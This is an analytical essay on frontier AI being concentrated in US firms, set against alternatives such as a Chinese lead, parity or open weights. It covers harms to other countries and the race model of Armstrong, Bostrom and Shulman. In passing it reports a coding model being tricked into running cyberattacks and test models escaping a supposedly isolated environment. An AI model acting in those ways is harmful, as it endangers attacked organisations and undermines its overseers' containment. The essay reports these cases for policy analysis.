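# Concentration of frontier AI in US technology firms: the risk for other countries compared with the alternatives

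## What is concentrated in the United States, and what are the alternatives?

A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the world's most capable AI models. Chinese developers are some months behind. Almost every other country uses models that foreign companies built and mostly run, and could not quickly replace them.

For several years, dependence on US AI firms looked like an industrial problem, like the one many countries already had with search engines and cloud storage. It became a security problem once the models could find flaws in software, carry out most of the steps of a cyberattack and support military operations. Then in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the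 withdrawal demonstrated a dependency that had until then been theoretical.

Dependence on American firms can be dangerous and still be less dangerous than the alternatives. To judge whether it is, we need to know what is concentrated, what the realistic alternatives are, which harms to count, and for whom.

### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can, for example, draft a contract, repair a program and translate a letter. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers who want a fixed definition need a numerical threshold. California's law on frontier AI sets it at 10^26 arithmetic operations used to build the model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) use this threshold in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* to decide which countries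 host a frontier developer, meaning a company or other body able to train such models. Estimates put both Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada below the threshold.

Training begins with a very large network of numbers set more or less at random. The developer shows the network a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of word fragments over more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding it for following instructions and finishing tasks. The final numbers are called the weights, and for practical purposes they are the model, because anyone with a copy can run it.

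Inference is running a finished model to get answers or work from it. Training and inference both need compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 17 times the figure two years earlier. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to serving about a billion users. A country that only wants to run models for its own ministries and firms needs far less hardware than a frontier developer.

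A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps. Users send requests over the internet to a data centre that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can change the price, the rules or the model itself, or close a user's account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run on their own machines, and nobody can recall a copy. A current example is *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Downloading it is free, but running it takes hardware that a finance ministry can afford and a village school cannot. At one byte per weight, just holding the weights takes 2.8 terabytes, about the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips.

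### How much of it is American

Most of the figures on concentration come from the Stanford survey and two other sources. *Geopolitics of AI* is a running collection by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and models. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* is an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched in April 2026 and updated in August.

| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
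|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, since 2022 (published October 2026) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Performance of AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| Models at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index, 2023 to December 2025 | all | none | none | Epoch AI |

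The May 2025 figures are best read as a baseline. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, relies on them, as does the CNAS statement that the United States and China hold 90% of frontier compute. The newer estimate uses customs records, so China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% does not necessarily mean that it lost ground. The Chinese figure is also less certain than the US one. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese chips have done little so far to close the gap, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

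Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The share of compute located in the United States is nearly the same, but this is a coincidence, since these companies also own data centres abroad. A data centre can be subject to another country's planning laws and run on its electricity grid while a US company controls it.

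The count of notable models understates the US lead. Curators pick the models by hand, and a model can qualify by being historically significant or much cited, as well as by being state of the art. The last row of the table uses a stricter test, which only the United States met until the end of 2025.

Many governments are seeking "sovereign AI", meaning national control over some part of AI, whether chips, data centres, models, data or rules. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 such government-backed projects in 67 countries. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's exposure from American cloud services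 to American chips without removing it. That seems right, but exposure to cloud services is more urgent because a supplier can close an account in an afternoon, while chips already installed keep working.

The United States depends on companies in other countries for its AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the fast memory used with those chips. Each of these steps is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that whoever controls it can deny others access.

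### How far behind the others are

Lag is the time between when a capability appears in the best model and when it reaches a rival model or a given country. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates for 2026 vary more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were only four months behind the best closed ones over the first five months of the year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked only at hacking skills, estimated a gap of four to seven months,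 down from six to ten through most of 2025 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model above. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the American lead as all but erased, citing a coding test on which K3 outscored the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four months behind, and more probably six, and suspected that it did better on tests than in practical use.

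A model can match the frontier at building web pages and still fall well short of it on the hardest tasks. The evidence suggests that K3 does fall short, at least for hacking. In joint AISI and CAISI tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on any of 41 target flaws, while the most capable closed models succeeded on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same results from them.

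The gap also widens and narrows as new models are released. On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other American flagships at 53, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By 4 December, after further American releases, it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warns of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls (laws that let a government forbid or license the supply of a technology to foreigners) and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output).

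The American lead in 2026 is probably four to nine months, with moments of near-parity on particular tests. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* puts the lead at 2.7% in March 2026, but such a small percentage can mislead. The four-month gap that Epoch AI measured was about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two generations of OpenAI's flagship model.

Everyone else is much further behind. Some governments pay for models trained from scratch at home. About two-thirds of these have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with Kimi's 2.8 trillion, and CNAS judges all of them to be far behind the frontier. One of the larger models, South Korea's A.X K1, has 519 billion weights. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained it on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2025.

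In most countries, customers get a new closed American model on about the same day as American customers do. Relying on these models therefore gives a country the shortest available lag behind the frontier for as long as access lasts, which is awkward for anyone who wants independence.

### Five alternatives

US firms currently lead by some months, followed by good Chinese open-weight models. A country that lost access to American models tomorrow would fall back on the Chinese ones, which are roughly as capable as American models were last spring. Any alternative has to be better than this combination, which is harder to improve on than an American monopoly would be.

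1. A Chinese lead. Chinese developers would make the best models and American ones would trail. They would have to get there from a seven-to-one disadvantage in compute. Dependent countries, those that host no frontier developer and use models made elsewhere, would exchange one supplier for another, and Beijing would decide who gets access. In Segal's account the Chinese Communist Party is clearly in command of its technology firms, whereas in the United States the question of who governs AI, the firms or the state, is still open.

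2. US–Chinese parity, with neither side ahead by more than a few weeks. On one index, for part of October 2026, the world looked like this. Dependent countries would have a second supplier to turn to, and two rival governments would each have reason to fear falling behind.

3. Capable open-weight models everywhere. Parity concerns who is ahead; this concerns whether everybody can hold a copy of something good enough. It exists in part already. It lasts only as long as some developer near the frontier goes on publishing weights, and at the moment that depends heavily on a few Chinese companies.

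4. A frontier developer run by allied countries, for instance by European states together with Japan, South Korea and Canada. None exists. Mistral is the nearest thing, and CNAS finds that no supplier outside the United States offers anything as complete across chips, cloud and models.

5. An agreed international limit, under which the United States, China and others would cap how capable models may become or how much compute may go into training them. There is no such agreement. A limit would not by itself move any data centres or weights out of the United States, but it would change how much power their owners could draw from them.

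These alternatives can combine. Parity might well arrive together with open weights, since Moonshot publishes its best models, and an allied developer could agree to a limit.

### Which harms to compare

Three of the harms come from the supplier. The simplest is loss of access, when a government or a company switches the service off. Segal expects that firms could cut off weaker states in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. Coercion means using the possibility of a cutoff to extract something else, such as a trade concession or a vote, and it can work without anyone being cut off. In February 2026, CNAS (2026) described many countries as hedging against the risk that Washington would use their dependence as leverage. Surveillance includes both a supplier or its government reading what foreign users send and a state using AI to watch people. Because of this risk, Abu Dhabi's government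 cloud, which runs on Oracle's technology, comes with a promise that sensitive data will stay in the emirate.

Criminals or states can misuse a model even if its supplier means no harm. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding model into attacking about thirty organisations, with the model doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. AI can also cause harm that nobody intends, through accidents or loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got out of what it believed was an isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor containment more than the models. The most extreme case in this category is an AI system that people can no longer correct or stop.

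Countries could go to war over the lead in AI, or because AI makes an attack look more likely to succeed. Economic loss includes fees paid abroad, and the jobs and industries that AI displaces in a country that owns none of the companies responsible.

An alternative can reduce some of the seven harms while worsening others or barely changing them. Open weights nearly eliminate the risk of losing access, but for the same reason, no one can cut off a criminal who uses them. An international limit might reduce accidents but do little about coercion, since whoever held the best permitted models could still withhold them.

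### Four kinds of country

The same harm also weighs differently depending on what a country is to Washington.

The United States has promised to defend its treaty allies, such as Britain, Germany and Japan, and their armed forces already work with American technology. Non-aligned middle powers, such as India and Indonesia, have no such promise but have enough wealth, industry or market size to bargain over AI. (Chatham House, a London institute, defines "middle powers" differently, as all countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but aim to influence AI.) Small or poor countries, such as Nepal or Papua New Guinea, have little to bargain with and mostly accept what they are offered. Adversaries of the United States, such as Iran, Russia and North Korea, have little or no lawful access to American models. China is also an adversary, but this report counts it among the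 alternatives because it has frontier ambitions of its own.

The boundaries between these groups of countries are not sharp. The Philippines is a treaty ally but also a lower-income country that began its first sovereign AI project only in 2026. The United Arab Emirates has no mutual-defence treaty with the United States, yet it and Japan together account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed sovereign AI investment.

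The US military used Anthropic's Claude to support its operations in Iran, Segal reports, and countries have very different stakes in such use. Japan relies on American forces to deter its neighbours, so a better model for those forces gives it added protection that it did not have to build. For Iran, the same model is part of an attack. Indian planners have to consider whether such a model would protect India or be used against it in a future quarrel with Washington. For Nepal, military use matters much less than the price of a subscription and whether the model writes good Nepali.

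An alliance with the United States does not always protect a country's access to AI models. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, Japan, a US ally, lost access to them, as did India. Iran was unaffected because it already had no lawful access.

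## Why might other countries prefer American dominance to a rival state's lead?

Supporters of American dominance do not have to show that the United States is benevolent. They have to show that a rival in front would be worse. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some state will lead in AI.
2. The leader will gain great military and economic power over everyone else.
3. Elections, courts, a free press and competing firms restrain how the United States uses such power.
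4. The United States needs its allies, so it has reason to treat them well.
5. A rival, which in practice means China, would use the same power more harshly.

Conclusion: other countries should want the United States to lead.

The fullest version of this argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share in AI's benefits to any country that backed it, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no equal. In June 2026 his *Policy on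 the AI Exponential* proposed that members share chips and chipmaking equipment, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Staying outside the coalition would become steadily less attractive.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made a more military case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which has a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is more commercial. It calls for exporting American chips, models and standards to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, so that these countries do not turn to rivals. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres at home and asks them to invest in American AI infrastructure in return. OpenAI presents the deal as a choice of democratic over authoritarian AI.

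Anthropic and OpenAI would profit from the policies they recommend, and the White House answers to American voters. Their argument could still be right, but none of the three was responsible for assessing what is good for other countries, such as Indonesia.

### Will one state lead?

Aschenbrenner expected a short race with a clear winner. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he forecast AI that could do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later, because AI would by then be speeding up AI research. Amodei likewise argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that each generation of AI helps to design and train the next, so whoever is ahead may be able to extend their lead until nobody can catch up.

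The American lead has not grown like that so far, and is still a matter of months. But AI has only recently begun to do a large share of AI research, so the past size of the lead is weak evidence about the next few years.

"Leading in AI" may also be too vague to support the argument. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. The top spot could pass from an American firm to a Chinese one from one month to the next. Bauschard considers a lead worth worrying about when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if one side's cyberattacks succeed and the other cannot detect them or recover.

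Another objection is that talk of an inevitable race helps to cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a matter of national security makes the dangerous world being described more likely. This is a good reason for the American and Chinese governments to be careful how they talk about AI, but most dependent countries have so little influence over the race that they can reasonably take it as given.

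A bigger problem for other countries is that the argument offers only two options. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, compares two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and Chinese firms sell to few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese data centres supply cheap, good-enough AI to much of the world. The second future is close to parity, much like the situation in December 2026, so an argument against a Chinese lead does not necessarily apply to it.

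Anthropic considers the spread of Chinese AI a danger because it would give Beijing influence over the countries that buy it. A finance ministry in Jakarta might see a second supplier. If Washington cut the ministry off from American models today, it could switch to Chinese models that are less than a year behind. In the future Anthropic prefers, where the US leads by 12 to 24 months, the ministry's fallback would be one to two years behind, and American threats to cut it off would carry more weight.

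### How much power would a lead bring?

Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his comparison, in which an American-led coalition with newer technology routed a large Iraqi army.

There is already some evidence from the battlefield. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how the Pentagon's Maven system, running on Anthropic's Claude and software from the data firm Palantir, helped planners select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. American forces went on to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In an earlier test, a cell of 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person cell that had chosen targets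 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures show a large saving in staff time, but they are weaker evidence that AI affects who wins wars, since the United States could already overpower Iran's air defences before it had Claude.

Bauschard adds that a country with a better model still has to find the minerals, run the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to the front to put drones into use, and China is strong at much of this. Nuclear weapons also limit what the leading country could do. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI might get around this limit by finding hidden submarines, disabling the satellites that detect launches, or taking over a country through surveillance and propaganda without ever creating an obvious moment to retaliate. He concedes that these things may prove impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

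A lead of several years would probably be decisive against most countries, though a lead of a few months might not be. This is true whichever country leads. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI fighting countries without it to humans fighting mice. If that is right, Germany and Brazil would be just as badly outmatched by the United States as by China. The more power a lead brings, the more the case for American dominance depends on American restraint.

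### How strong are American checks, and whom do they protect?

Amodei does not take that restraint for granted. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of non-democratic countries with large data centres and AI companies such as his own. Soldiers and officials can refuse an unlawful order, but a government could get around this safeguard by using AI systems, which need very few people to run them. Amodei writes that some democracies are already losing other safeguards.

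The best-known measurements of democracy come from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. *Democratic Backsliding Reaches Western Democracies* (March 2026), a summary of V-Dem's annual report, reports that the American score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in one year and that the country's rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. The Pew Research Center puts the new score at 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest since 1965, after a long period at 0.80 or above that ended in 2017. Two other evaluations that Pew compared also show a decline.

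The drop is largest in the checks the argument relies on. V-Dem's measures of how far Congress and the courts constrain the president fell to their lowest levels in over 100 years. V-Dem no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, only as an electoral one, although Democracy Without Borders notes that such labels are less certain for countries close to a threshold. The score could also change again because V-Dem rates elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote and not the November 2026 midterms.

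Expert ratings are subjective, and experts who dislike a president may rate the country too low. Even a generous correction for this would leave a substantial fall in the US score and a very wide gap with China, which scores close to zero. The comparison still favours the United States because American leaders still face elections they can lose and judges who rule against them.

It is less clear whether this helps a Kenyan or a German, because foreigners cannot vote in American elections and have much weaker protection under American law. In 2008, Congress let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Amodei similarly would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use but accepts that there is a legitimate case for them against foreign adversaries. The magazine Current Affairs objects to dividing countries into good democracies and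 bad autocracies, citing American conduct abroad.

Domestic checks on the US government sometimes help foreigners by accident. American importers sued over the tariffs that President Trump had imposed on most of the world under an emergency powers law, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not allow them. The ruling also benefited exporters in dozens of countries. But the tariffs had been in force for most of a year by then, and the administration soon announced new ones under a different law. A country that loses a critical AI service cannot wait that long for a court to rule.

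Competition between firms also gives foreigners some protection. If Anthropic raises its prices or changes its terms, a customer can switch to OpenAI or Google. But competition doesn't protect customers from a US government order that binds all three. The firms don't claim to be neutral, either. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, argued that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first.

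On balance, American checks on power make some abuses less likely than under a Chinese lead, especially those that also hurt Americans or that the press could expose. They give little protection against a policy that is lawful, popular at home and harmful only to other countries.

### Does the United States need its allies?

Scholars of international relations have argued for half a century over whether weaker states gain from having one dominant state. Much of the debate began with *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the length and depth of the 1930s slump on the lack of a leader. In his view, a leading country had to keep markets open for other countries' goods, go on lending in bad times and rescue banks in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was not yet willing. All countries benefit from these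 services whether or not they help provide them, so a small state has little reason to contribute. A very large state may gain enough to provide them alone. Political scientists developed this argument into hegemonic stability theory, the view that the world economy is more open and stable when one state dominates.

Robert Gilpin gave a less favorable account of dominance in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that a dominant state writes the rules mainly to suit itself. Other states go along because it provides security and a working economy, and because it can punish them if they don't. Over time, dominance becomes more expensive to maintain, technology spreads to rivals, and the order tends to end in a major war.

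AI fits both accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Firefox users in Nepal are safer as a result and paid nothing, which is the kind of benefit Kindleberger had in mind. Gilpin's account seems to fit access to the model itself better, because the model's owner can refuse access to anyone.

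A third account explains why a dominant state might accept limits. In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argues that weaker states fear both that a powerful state will dominate them and that it will abandon them. After 1945 the United States eased both fears by tying itself to institutions such as NATO, in which allies had a voice. In return it got willing partners, who take fewer resources to manage than reluctant ones, and an order that might survive a decline in its power. Ikenberry thinks a democracy can commit to limits more credibly than an autocracy, since foreigners can watch its debates and lobby its officials.

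Both fears apply directly to AI, because using access to coerce other countries is a form of domination and cutting them off is a form of abandonment. The binding institution does not yet exist. Under Amodei's June proposal, each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, which presumably includes Washington's authority to stop exports. Amodei published the proposal on 11 June 2026, and the next day the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its newest models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts.

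By Ikenberry's logic, a leading state gains most from binding itself to rules when it expects to weaken, because the rules will protect it later. If AI lets the leader keep pulling further ahead, that state has less to gain from such a bargain. This weakens the case for expecting the United States to limit its own power, especially for people who expect the most from American dominance.

How Washington treats its partners will also depend on what it thinks winning means. Leicht, in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, distinguishes three views that compete in both capitals:

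- If AI is mainly a weapon, the leader shares it with a small trusted circle and guards it from everyone else.
- If AI is more like oil, the leader sells as much as it can. Any country with money to spend does fairly well.
- If AI is a tool for building alliances, the leader trades access for loyalty, and partners may have to give up dealing with the other side.

Leicht reads the 2025 AI Action Plan as closest to the second view, and the Biden administration's earlier export rules as the third. The June 2026 cutoff looks more like the first. A dependent country that signs up while one view guides US policy may face a policy based on another a year later.

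The United States cannot make leading AI chips without the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and it needs other countries for bases, intelligence or markets. It has little need for many poor countries, so its dependence on others gives Nepal very little reason to prefer American dominance.

Being needed by the United States does not guarantee good treatment either. In January 2026 President Trump threatened Denmark and seven other European members of NATO with tariffs to force the sale of Greenland, a Danish territory. The Netherlands was among them, despite its monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. A month earlier the Danish Defence Intelligence Service had written that the United States no longer rules out military force even against allies. Trump withdrew the tariff threat within days, after talks with the head of NATO. An optimistic reading is that the alliance worked,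 because the Europeans objected together and Washington backed down. Danish planners would probably also conclude that Washington had been willing to use a dependency against an ally, and that their reliance on American AI is another dependency.

### Would China be harsher?

Anthropic's case against a Chinese lead starts with how the Chinese government treats people in China. In Xinjiang, state security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to control ethnic minorities. Governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. China has also sold surveillance technology to autocrats abroad, who use it to stifle dissent, and its hackers have broken into the computer systems of governments and companies around the world.

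All this is strong evidence about life under the Chinese state, but weaker evidence about what Beijing would do to a country on another continent. Taiwan faces the danger of conquest. Japan, India and the Philippines have territorial disputes with China, which better Chinese drones or cyberweapons would make more dangerous. Distant countries are also at risk. China restricted imports from Australia in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and from Lithuania in 2021 in a dispute over Taiwan. But trade restrictions do much less harm than an invasion, and the United States uses them too.

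China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several this century, most recently against Iran. Iran's government would find it absurd to call China the harsher power, and Venezuela's might agree. But for most of the period since 1979 China was too weak to fight far from home, so its record is only weak evidence of how it would behave with the world's best AI.

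A country's rulers and its people can also prefer different outcomes. An autocrat may prefer a Chinese lead because Chinese suppliers don't ask whether their technology will be used against dissidents, while the dissidents would probably prefer most alternatives for the same reason.

### What do people abroad think?

In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries, including about 28,000 people outside the United States, whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The United States ranked above China, but neither had the trust of a majority, and the European Union's best-known developer, Mistral, falls short of the frontier.

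Pew's question was about regulation, and someone might trust the EU to write the rules but still prefer that the US military have better models than China's. Pew also asked it in the first half of 2025, before the tariff threats over Greenland and the cutoff of June 2026, and opinion may well have shifted since.

However, China scored higher than the United States in a survey of general opinion about countries. The Alliance of Democracies, a Danish foundation, surveyed more than 111,000 people in 100 countries in April 2025 for its *Democracy Perception Index*. The United States had a net rating (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) of −5, down from +22 a year earlier, while China's was +14. Many people seem to like China better than the United States but still trust China less with AI rules, though this is uncertain because the two surveys covered different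 countries.

Views also differ between kinds of country, which averages don't show. Pew also asked people in 2025 to name the greatest threat to their country. In Canada, a treaty ally, 59% named the United States, but more than half also named it as their most important ally. People in Japan usually named China as the greatest threat and the United States as the most important ally.

### An example with invented numbers

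A simple calculation shows why two sensible governments can disagree. Expected loss is the chance that the leading state uses its AI against a country, multiplied by the damage if it does. Suppose only the United States or China can lead, and compare two other countries. The first is a US treaty ally that has a maritime dispute with China. The second is non-aligned, far from China and often in trade disputes with the United States. All figures are invented. The chances cover ten years, and damage is a percentage of one year's national income.

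| Country | Who leads | Chance of hostile use | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally near China | United States | 4% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Ally near China | China | 15% | 60 | 9.0 |
| Distant non-aligned country | United States | 15% | 20 | 3.0 |
| Distant non-aligned country | China | 8% | 20 | 1.6 |

The ally should strongly prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. The chance that the United States turns on it would have to rise from 4% to above 45% before a Chinese lead became the better option, so the ally could still prefer an American lead even if American democracy weakened. The distant country should prefer a Chinese lead, but only slightly. It would prefer an American lead if it came to believe that the chance of hostile American action was below 8%.

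Amodei would object that the table leaves out the worst case, in which a leader uses AI to establish lasting control over everyone. Suppose the distant country puts the chance of this at 1% under a Chinese lead and 0.5% under an American one, with damage of 500, or five years' income. Its expected loss rises to 6.6 under a Chinese lead and 5.5 under an American one, so it now prefers an American lead. But if it raises the American figure from 0.5% to just 0.75%, it prefers a Chinese lead again. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a quarter of a percentage point, so a country like this does not know which lead it should prefer.

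The United States already uses AI against adversaries such as Iran, which would almost certainly prefer a rival state's lead. A small, poor country may be unlikely to face deliberate hostility from either side, and will care more about the price of AI and the risk of being neglected.

A country that prefers an American lead doesn't necessarily have a reason to buy American AI, because its purchases may barely change the odds of who leads. Suppose the ally buys only American AI, and that this lowers the chance of a Chinese lead by a tenth of a percentage point. The gap between its two expected losses is 8.2% of a year's income, so the benefit is 0.0082% of a year's income. If American models cost it an extra 0.1% of a year's income, it pays about twelve times the benefit and would need other reasons to buy them. A country that controls a chokepoint could have more influence. If its export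 decisions shifted the odds by five percentage points, the benefit would be 0.41% of a year's income, which could justify a substantial sacrifice.

If fifty allies bought American models together, they might raise the chance of an American lead by five percentage points. Each would then gain 0.41% at a cost of 0.1%, so the group would benefit. But each ally would gain more by buying the cheaper models while the other forty-nine bought American ones.

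## Does a single leading country make accidents, misuse and war less likely?

A country that builds no AI can still be harmed by accidents, crimes or wars elsewhere, because it uses much of the same software and depends on much of the same trade. In 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with a destructive program called NotPetya. It spread far beyond Ukraine, forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to rebuild much of its computer network, and did about $10 billion of damage worldwide by the White House's estimate.

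AI makes cyberattacks cheaper to attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski cite results reported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in March 2026 from tests of AI models in a simulated attack on a company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. At that price, an attacker can afford to target a district hospital in Nepal as well as a bank in London. AI-run campaigns have so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which are probably more common where a government has few security staff.

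A dependent country has little say over how carefully developers work, so it has to hope that they have their own reasons to be careful. One argument for American dominance is that a leader with no close rival can be careful without losing its lead.

### A model of the race

The best-known version of this argument is a mathematical model only a few pages long. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. The model has five variables:

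- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of skill. When it is low, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the chance that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0 a team does not mind who wins. At 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

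Safety slows a team down, so each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the level of enmity, so its expected gain is *s* × *e* × *x*/µ. With *n* teams, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of *x*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain and loss are equal, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1, so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows.

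If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the top two matters. The runner-up can win by setting its safety level below the leader's by slightly more than this gap, so the leader has to lower its own safety until the runner-up no longer finds this worthwhile. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader that is 1 ahead runs no risk.

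Setting µ at 2 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody knows the real value of µ or *e*. In the model, the risk is lower when there are fewer teams and when they are friendlier, as one would expect. It is also lower when teams know less about how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which extra teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely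 to win against a large field.

### Several American firms race one another

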